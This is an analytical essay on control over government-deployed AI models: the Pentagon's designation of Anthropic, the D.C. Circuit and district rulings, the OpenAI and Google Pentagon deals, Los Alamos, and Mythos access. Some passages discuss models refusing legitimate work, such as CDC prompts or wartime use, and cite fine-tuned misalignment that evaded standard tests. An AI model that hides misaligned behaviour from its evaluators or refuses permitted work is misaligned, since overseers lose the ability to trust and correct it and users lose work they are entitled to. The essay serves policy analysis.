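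Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, and within days the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days, by early September. Negotiations had not quite ended on 4 March, when Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been exchanging drafts with Amodei since December, wrote to him that "we are very close here".

Civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon could also switch Claude off, but Hegseth wanted a "seamless transition", which suggests that parts of the military had come to depend on it. So a customer with full technical control of a model may still be unable to do without it for a while.

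### Venezuela and Iran

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Press reports that Anthropic later submitted to the court said the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software contractor, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes how the Pentagon used the episode. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation, which made him wonder whether the company might "cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

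Lin found little evidence for the accusation. The government's records did not show whether the executive had worried about Claude's competence, the morality of the operation or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use of Claude, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to it. Michael himself maintained that the existing terms clearly permitted it. These facts establish that somebody at Anthropic asked a question, but not what Claude did in the operation.

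Less is known about Claude's role in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. The phase-out had not yet removed Claude from military systems. The Next Web wrote in June that Claude was reportedly running in Palantir's Maven system, which helped the military strike targets. Amodei said that a human made the final decision in such strikes, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in one that hit a school in Minab. One would expect this answer from a supplier that could not see the Pentagon's prompts.

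Anthropic could not see how its model was being used, so asking a contractor was one of the few ways it could find out whether customers were following its terms. The Pentagon then cited the question as a reason to distrust the company, which might discourage another developer in the same position from asking.

### Michael's memorandum and Judge Lin's ruling

The government's case rested mostly on a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also feared "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and wrote that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or back doors.

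Anthropic answered that it could not reach an installed model and that such a model could not change by itself. Lin found no explanation in the government's records, even in outline, of how the company could do what Michael feared. The records also gave no reason why the Pentagon's own tests would miss drift or hidden biases. By the time she ruled, the government had backed away from the claim about back doors and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

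Michael had also written that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later traced this claim to a meeting on 4 December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said there that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. This would have resembled a dual key, except that the model would have worked as usual if nobody had made the call.

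The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Its lawyers wrote that the company could "preemptively and surreptitiously" alter a model before delivering it, whatever rights the Pentagon had under the contract. Lin reasoned that if the danger existed regardless of the contract, Anthropic could not have removed it by signing, and its refusal to sign could not explain the punishment.

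Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. In her view, the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also concluded that the designation went beyond the procurement law Hegseth had cited, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier, but objected to its labelling Anthropic a saboteur.

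Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticised her for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that a supplier creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, had filed a brief for the government in the parallel case. His description fits Anthropic's contract well but not the deployment, because Anthropic had no means of exercising its reserved right during an operation. Hegseth, who had ordered Claude's removal, threatened commanders' access to it more than Anthropic did.

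### "Trapped in amber"

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws. Challenges to designations under the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April its judges declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war. MeriTalk reported that, with Lin's earlier injunction in force, Anthropic was excluded from Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies.

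At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas told the lawyers to forget about "the kill switch in real time", since the Pentagon would still be concerned that Claude was unpredictable even if Anthropic could not switch it off, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", meaning further limits that Anthropic might add.

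The court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny its use, among other things. The majority read "manipulate" as skilful control and "deny" as declining to allow something, so neither word required a bad motive. The two judges did not doubt Anthropic's noble intentions, but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

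Anthropic had told the court that it had no back door or remote off switch. The majority answered that the company still shaped Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Anthropic may be unable to reach an installed model, but a military that wants to keep up must keep replacing it with new versions that Anthropic trains. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority also took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

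The two courts drew opposite conclusions about free speech from the same timeline. Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning that the Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. According to the majority, Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had responded with a large contract and kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for safeguards on AI weapons. Lin had noted that the two limits were just as old and that the Pentagon had also accepted them for two years, so in her view the change was that the dispute had become public.

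The timing doesn't show whether officials were reacting to Anthropic's position on the contract or to its speech, because Anthropic's final refusal and its public statement were the same document. What officials wrote at the time is better evidence, but it supports both explanations. Hegseth's demand for "full, unrestricted access" to Claude for lawful purposes concerned the contract, while Michael cited speech when he wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

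Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the meaning of the 2018 law. She read "manipulate" in light of the other terms in the list, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and thought it required subversion and deceit. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor that is willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon dislikes is treated as certain to manipulate its own product. The company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar complaint on behalf of the technology industry, which had supported Anthropic in court. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when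 Congress's own words described different threats.

The facts met only half of Henderson's condition, "willing and able." Anthropic was willing to enforce its two limits, but it could not enforce them on a model the Pentagon already had. It could enforce them only through models it had not yet delivered, and only if the Pentagon accepted those models.

The two rulings can stand together because the laws differ. Katsas wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, which requires an adversary. Her order removed one designation, and the September ruling left the other in place. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20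 November, when Morse (2026) counted three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* Morse thought a rehearing was likely.

### Custody without a guard

On the facts Lin found, Anthropic had less control over Claude Gov than the United States had over its bombs on German aircraft in 1960. American custody of those bombs was largely "fictional", but it included a soldier beside the plane who would have noticed a take-off. Anthropic had nobody placed to notice a forbidden use and no lock on the model. Judging by the nuclear record, the Pentagon could use Claude for either forbidden purpose whenever it liked, to the extent that the model complied, and nothing in the undisputed facts suggests otherwise.

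It is harder to explain why Hegseth was so determined to fight a limit that could not physically stop him. The undisputed facts include no allegation that the Pentagon broke either limit while they were in force. The Pentagon asked for permission, and when Anthropic refused, it began getting rid of the model.

The Pentagon chose to fight publicly over an unenforceable clause rather than quietly ignore it. One likely reason is that much of the work went through contractors. A company such as Palantir has its own lawyers and its own business with Anthropic, and might hesitate to build something its licence forbids. The Pentagon also wanted Claude on a new platform, which required a new agreement. Hegseth seems to have cared about the principle as well, since he accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

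This makes operational control a weaker guide to what a partner will do, though not to what it can do. Anthropic's two limits shaped the Pentagon's behaviour even though the company could neither see nor stop the Pentagon's use of Claude. This came at great cost to Anthropic, which estimated that the ban could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

The parties' attitudes to written terms were also the reverse of those in 1960. Eisenhower's officials resisted a law that would have described the nuclear arrangements accurately, because vagueness let them share more than Congress had approved. The Pentagon in 2026 wanted the contract to match the practical freedom it already had.

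### Control through the next version

The D.C. Circuit was right that a developer has some control over a customer who needs its future models. Anthropic cannot affect an operation that is under way, but it can decide what the next model will be like, or decline to supply one. Either decision may take months to have any effect.

Anthropic could threaten to withhold the next model, but an old version of Claude keeps working without servicing, unlike the warheads in Ukraine. It becomes less useful only by comparison, as rivals and enemies get better models. The threat is also weak if the customer can buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Anthropic stood to lose more from a break than the Pentagon did, at least while the alternatives were nearly as good.

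A developer can change how its next model behaves, a form of control that nuclear sharing lacked. It can train the model to help with a translation but refuse to choose whom to kill, whereas a lock on a bomb cannot distinguish between targets. Such a refusal works even on a classified network that the developer cannot see. It is the only one of Anthropic's protections that could have restrained the Pentagon inside its own systems based on what the user asked.

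However, refusals can also block legitimate users, because a question about a dangerous germ is much the same whether it comes from an epidemiologist or a terrorist. In 2025 the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to give the agency suitable access, and Lin found no sign that anyone had imposed the limits maliciously or that the agency was unhappy with the outcome.

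The same kind of refusal during a battle is what Katsas feared, and General Lemnitzer had a similar fear about the locks on nuclear weapons. Commanders could send out the codes for those locks early, but no code turns off a refusal that a model learned in training. The user has to reword the request, or somebody has to retrain the model or supply a different one. The undisputed facts do not include whether the Pentagon could fine-tune Claude Gov itself. If it could, it might have been able to remove refusals, as outsiders have done with other models.

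Refusals also limit what customers can do only if the developer trains the model to refuse, and Anthropic designed Claude Gov for customers whose legitimate work includes much that a commercial model would turn down. There is no public information on how far it would have refused to help with mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Surveillance would probably be harder to refuse, because an analyst can divide it into thousands of routine requests to summarise a file or match a name.

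The Pentagon's fear that Anthropic could secretly change a model before delivering it is less far-fetched than its claim about an off switch. Testers can examine only a sample of a model's behaviour, and standard questions largely failed to reveal the misalignment in the GPT-4o models that Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned. A developer might therefore be able to hide a refusal from the Pentagon's evaluators, although nobody produced evidence that Anthropic had tried or planned to.

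But every developer that trains a model has this power. If the Pentagon replaced Anthropic, the new supplier could do the same. An "all lawful uses" clause wouldn't remove the power either, as the government's own lawyers implied when they said that the risk existed whatever the contract provided. The clause does make a hidden restriction a breach of contract, and the Pentagon may learn something about a supplier's intentions from its willingness to sign. If this power alone justified a designation, the Pentagon could designate all its AI suppliers, so the majority's ruling makes most sense as a judgement about Anthropic's intentions, even though Katsas wrote that motives were irrelevant.

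To reduce its dependence on any developer's next version, the Pentagon would need to be able to retrain models itself, keep several suppliers, or test each new model much more thoroughly, and removing one company does none of these things.

### A partner that can coerce the owner

NATO allies could put pressure on the United States by closing a runway or asking it to remove its bombs, but they could not prosecute the American government, forbid other countries to trade with it, or order it to build a bomb to their design. The Pentagon is part of a government that has comparable powers over Anthropic, and within a few days in February its leaders used or threatened to use most of them.

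An order under the Defense Production Act would have mattered most for control. The Pentagon could already run its existing Claude model on any prompt, so the order would have been useful mainly for getting the new deployment and later models on its own terms. If the government can compel a company to train the next version without certain refusals, the control the company has through training new versions lasts only as long as the government tolerates it. Hegseth chose the designation instead, so neither court had to decide whether the Act permits such an order.

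The ban on contractors was meant to put pressure on Anthropic indirectly. More than a hundred business customers wrote to Anthropic with doubts about dealing with it, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. A host country could never have penalized the United States for its nuclear policy in this way, because the United States was stronger and the host relied on it for protection. In this case, Anthropic owned the technology but relied on the U.S. government for its legal right to do business.

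Unlike a state in a dispute with another state, Anthropic could sue its partner in a court that the partner normally obeys. Lin stopped most of the measures within a month of Trump's order. But the lawsuits concerned the punishment, and Anthropic did not ask any court to make the Pentagon respect the two limits. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to move to another supplier.

Anthropic's other advantage was that the government wanted its next model. On 7 April, less than two weeks after Lin's injunction, the company announced that it would make Mythos, a new model with exceptional hacking abilities, available for defensive cybersecurity work. Ten days later Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. According to news reports, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos at about the same time. The government's lawyers were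 then preparing to argue that the military could not trust Anthropic.

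## The terms other developers and partners accepted, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI signed contracts with the Pentagon in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, the same as Anthropic's. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages of contract papers that the outlet sued to obtain. The companies promised to brief officers on what coming models could do, run simulated crises with them and forecast the dangers of their products. In return, the Pentagon could share its test data and its plans for using AI.

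Those contracts covered prototypes. In 2026, OpenAI and Google agreed to different terms for classified networks, while Anthropic refused. By then OpenAI had already delivered a model's weights to another part of the US government.

### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory designs nuclear weapons for the Department of Energy. In January 2025 it announced that OpenAI would install its latest reasoning models on Venado, the laboratory's own supercomputer (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Researchers from Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two American weapons laboratories, would also use the models.

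That May, OpenAI sent the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases under armed guard, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that by late August its Venado supercomputer was on a classified network and running o3 for work such as studying how plutonium ages. The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet. Scientists type questions at their desks, much as they would with ChatGPT. Gary Grider, head of high-performance computing there, told Vox he was surprised "how fast people became dependent on it".

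The laboratory can therefore run o3 without OpenAI's help, and OpenAI has no evident way to switch it off from outside. Los Alamos also decides what Venado is used for, and it cut off several unclassified research projects when it moved the machine to the classified network. OpenAI still decides which newer models to offer. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) says the company deployed "advanced reasoning models" on Venado for the three laboratories to share, and does not mention any OpenAI filters or logs.

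Whether the licence lets Los Alamos retrain the model is not public. The laboratory has ample computing power, since Venado contains 2,560 of NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips, but it would also need weights that its staff can read and alter. Few partners are better at guarding secrets, so theft is probably a smaller risk there than at most companies. Misuse is harder to define, because a refusal that keeps an amateur from learning about warheads would only hinder people whose job is to maintain them.

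### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached its agreement on classified networks on 27 February 2026, the day Trump ordered federal agencies to drop Anthropic. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI published the next day, lists three red lines: mass surveillance of Americans, autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The first two were also Anthropic's red lines.

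The contract wording that OpenAI published is looser than the red lines. It lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", a term Anthropic had refused. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when the parties signed. The published text only partly supports this, because it gives a date, January 2023, for the directive on testing autonomous weapons but no date for the rules that require human control.

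OpenAI puts more weight on the technical arrangements. Its models run only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices in the field. OpenAI runs the safety stack around them and can update its classifiers. The company says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. Engineers with security clearances help the military use the system, and cleared safety researchers are to stay involved. OpenAI could also end the contract if the Pentagon broke it.

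OpenAI contrasted this with other developers that had loosened their safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. That is a fair description of Claude on Pentagon networks, and it also seems to fit OpenAI's own arrangement at Los Alamos. OpenAI said it had held back from classified Pentagon work because its safeguards were not ready, but by then o3 had been on a classified network in New Mexico for about six months.

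If OpenAI's description is accurate, it has much more operational control over its Pentagon models than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, because it can see at least some of what users do and can block a request. Hegseth had told Amodei that no supplier would ever have a veto, yet within days the Pentagon accepted a supplier that was technically able to exercise one. OpenAI had conceded in writing that every lawful use was allowed, which may have mattered more to Hegseth than where the filters ran. Perhaps he also expected that OpenAI would never use them against a lawful order.

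### "Safety theater"

Critics dismissed OpenAI's protections as "safety theater". The charge has more force against some of them than others.

OpenAI argues that an autonomous weapon would need a model on board, so keeping its models in the cloud rules out such weapons. This is persuasive for a drone that must work after the enemy has jammed its radio, but less so for a weapon that still has a link, because a model in a distant data centre could choose a target and send the coordinates. The restriction also constrains the Pentagon little for now. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current language models are too large and slow to put inside something like a drone (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026).

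The surveillance clause was weak at first. It prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, in line with existing law. But Nolan cites legal experts who say agencies may lawfully buy personal data from brokers and have an AI system assemble it into a picture of someone's life. A promise to obey the law would not prevent that. Amodei made the same objection.

Customers boycotted ChatGPT, at least one senior employee resigned, and Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal. On 2 March OpenAI announced extra terms that prohibit deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased data. The Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service. These terms were stricter, but the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" limit what they prohibit. An analyst looking for a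 foreign spy might search the records of thousands of Americans without setting out to track any of them.

Outsiders cannot check how much OpenAI sees or what it may block. The government released the contract amendment of 27 February to The Intercept with the whole "System Oversight" section blacked out. The amendment also provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at the commands that direct operations. They are the nearest equivalent in AI to the American custodian on an allied airfield, since they work for the technology's owner, close to where others use it. But they are there mainly to help people use the model, whereas the custodian was there to guard the bomb. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, thinks such close collaboration casts doubt on the limits the companies say they have set.

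The contract's terms on refusals are also disputed. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) described a version that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed this language in a draft, but that OpenAI rejected it and the final contract omits it. However, The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the disputed version was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after the outlet had contacted OpenAI. A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI had agreed to an expanded contract with the same version number as the disputed one.

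The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, but it published the documents, and OpenAI does not deny that the Pentagon made the request. The request shows that the Pentagon saw refusals as a limit on its control. OpenAI says it has full discretion over its safety stack and won't supply models without safety training. If the final contract preserves that discretion, the protections have practical effect, because OpenAI can run a filter that blocks a request to the model, which a contract clause cannot do.

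### Google's promise to adjust its filters

The terms of Google's agreement are less certain because the important ones are known only from press reports. In late April 2026 the news site The Information reported that the Pentagon could use Gemini in classified work for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* noted that the report relied on a single anonymous source and that Google had not confirmed it. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* then reported that a source had confirmed the "all lawful use" term. The Information also reported that Google had agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request.

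Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent Google's classified deal, wrote publicly that the company "can't veto usage". In its own statement, Google expressed only its commitment to a "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release the papers on the deal.

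According to Nolan, the agreement states that Google's technology "is not intended for" and "should not be used for" those two purposes. Experts told her that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, read the terms as obliging Google to remove any technical safeguard that keeps the government from doing something lawful. He found no such obligation in OpenAI's contract, and thought OpenAI had obtained at least some guarantee against domestic surveillance. But he noted that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, and that the unpublished parts might undermine the guarantee.

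If the reports are right, Google may have kept the ability to filter the Pentagon's use of its models but given up the right to decide how to use that ability. Similarly, if a British officer at a Thor missile site had promised to turn his key whenever an American asked, he would still have had a key, but Britain would have had no veto. Google's engineers could in principle refuse to loosen a filter, but they would be breaking a contract with a customer that had just tried to shut Anthropic out of the defence industry.

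This complicates the idea that practical control matters more than what a contract says. A contract normally cannot give a partner an ability the partner lacks, but this one can let the Pentagon use Google's. Anyone who knew who runs the filters but had not read the terms would wrongly conclude that Google was in control.

Nearly 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the number had reached about a thousand by early May. In 2018 a similar protest had led Google to give up Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage. This time the company told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. xAI, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon had also accepted similar language on lawful use.

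### Apple and the users of Mythos

Google has a different arrangement with Apple. In January 2026 the two companies announced that Gemini would be the basis for the next generation of Apple's own models. Apple's AI features would continue to run on its devices and on Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed so that nobody, including its own staff, can read users' requests. Apple has chosen to give up the power to observe how people use the models, and Google does not get that power either.

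A model based on Gemini could be a retrained copy or a smaller model trained to imitate Gemini's answers. The second approach, called distillation, suits phones, which have no room for the original. The announcement did not make clear how far Apple may do either. In both cases Apple would have a model it can run and adapt without Google, which puts it closer to Microsoft under its OpenAI licence than to an ordinary customer. Google would also struggle to recall a distilled model once it was on millions of phones. Apple has its own reasons to prevent bad answers, since users would blame Apple for them.

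Anthropic gave away much less when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. Under Project Glasswing, these organisations could use the model to find flaws in their own software, but they did not receive the weights. A user of a hosted model can still save its answers and train another model on them. Doing this on a large scale takes many requests, which the host can notice.

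The choice of partners was the main safeguard against use by attackers. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software for the bank can also find them for an attacker, and the prompts may look much alike. An employee with access therefore has a dangerous tool for as long as the account stays open. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel for the British defence institute RUSI, reports that some security researchers with special access to AI companies' models are unsure what kind of access they have been given.

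### Allies who depend on access

Anthropic opened Project Glasswing to European organisations on 2 June 2026, giving bodies such as NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Claude Mythos 5. They lost it ten days later, on 12 June, when the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered that foreign nationals be cut off, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The stated reason was a perceived flaw that might let adversaries get round the model's safeguards. In *Access is Not Safety*, written for Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey judge that this reason was overstated. The government lifted the order on 1 July.

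The European users did not have to do anything wrong to lose the model. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey point out that Europe gets its most powerful cyber tool from a company that needs the US government's permission to supply it, and that the government can withdraw this permission at any time.

The US government was also increasing its control over access. Under an executive order in early June, companies could voluntarily let the government examine certain new models for 30 days before release, ahead of any other trusted partner. The threshold for which models qualify is classified. Later that month, the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026) in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*.

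Allies seeking access to AI models have less leverage than the countries that host American bombs. Italy can ground its own aircraft at Ghedi, and the United States would then have to find others. ENISA had nothing comparable to withhold, because Anthropic did not need its equipment or staff to run Mythos. The EU does have legal power over companies that sell models in Europe. Hurel notes that the EU's AI Office can demand access to a model to evaluate it, under published rules. But the right to inspect a model does not help an agency that wants to use one to repair its software.

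Hurel asks for published standards that set out who may have access to advanced models, what triggers a review and what recourse those left out have. She wants access to cover only what the user needs and to last for a defined time. She also thinks common standards would help developers, because a company that negotiates alone with Washington is easier to pressure. She responds to the objection that standards take years by proposing to agree on minimum disclosure first and formalise the rest later.

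Such rules might have made June's order harder to justify, but they could not have prevented it, because Lutnick's authority over Anthropic came from American law. Microsoft's 2025 promise to European customers has the same weakness. The company said it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud operations in Europe, but the service could be down during the lawsuit, even if Microsoft eventually won.

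Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want mid-sized countries to build advanced models together. They argue that a country like Sweden can either rely on systems that foreign suppliers may withhold, or limit its use of AI and fall behind economically and militarily. A partnership would give its members a model that no outsider could cut off. It would also give them a say in how developers train and test the model, which access alone does not. Sweden could contribute low-carbon electricity and researchers, and other members could contribute chips or data.

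The difficulty is that Europe has roughly a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States. New techniques can split one training run across data centres in several countries, but nobody has shown that the most attractive of them work for the largest models. Pooling would also not increase the total number of chips.

The plan resembles the multilateral nuclear force of the 1960s, which failed partly because its members could not agree on who would have a veto. A model is easier to share than a fleet, since each country could have its own copy of the weights and run it without asking the others. But then no member could stop another from misusing the model, and each extra copy would give thieves another chance to steal the weights. If the partners instead kept the weights on jointly run servers, they would have to decide who could switch those servers off.

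Governments that cannot wait have a simpler option in models with published weights. Hurel expects American restrictions to push more countries towards these models, many of them Chinese, and Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. They are usually weaker than the best American models, but a foreign government cannot withdraw a file already on a ministry's own computers. France made a similar judgement in the late 1950s, when it refused a stockpile of American warheads over which it would not have had primary control.

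The table shows who appears to have each power. The row for OpenAI's Pentagon models is based on the company's own description, the one for Google's on press reports, and the one for Apple on the January 2026 announcement.

| Arrangement | Run | Change | Observe | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos | The weapons laboratories | OpenAI supplies new models; the laboratory's right to retrain is not public | The laboratory | The laboratory |
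| OpenAI's models for the Pentagon | OpenAI, at the Pentagon's request | OpenAI | OpenAI, through classifiers and cleared staff; details secret | OpenAI can block requests or end the contract; the Pentagon can stop using the models |
| Google's Gemini for the Pentagon | The Pentagon, for any lawful purpose; hosting details not public | Google, which must adjust filters on request | Not public | The Pentagon; Google has no right to veto lawful use |
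| Google's Gemini at Apple | Apple | Apple, to an extent not public | Neither company, by design | Apple |
| Anthropic's Mythos for selected organisations and European bodies | Anthropic or its cloud partner, at the user's request | Anthropic | The host; Anthropic by agreement where a cloud partner hosts | Anthropic; the US government by ordering Anthropic to act |
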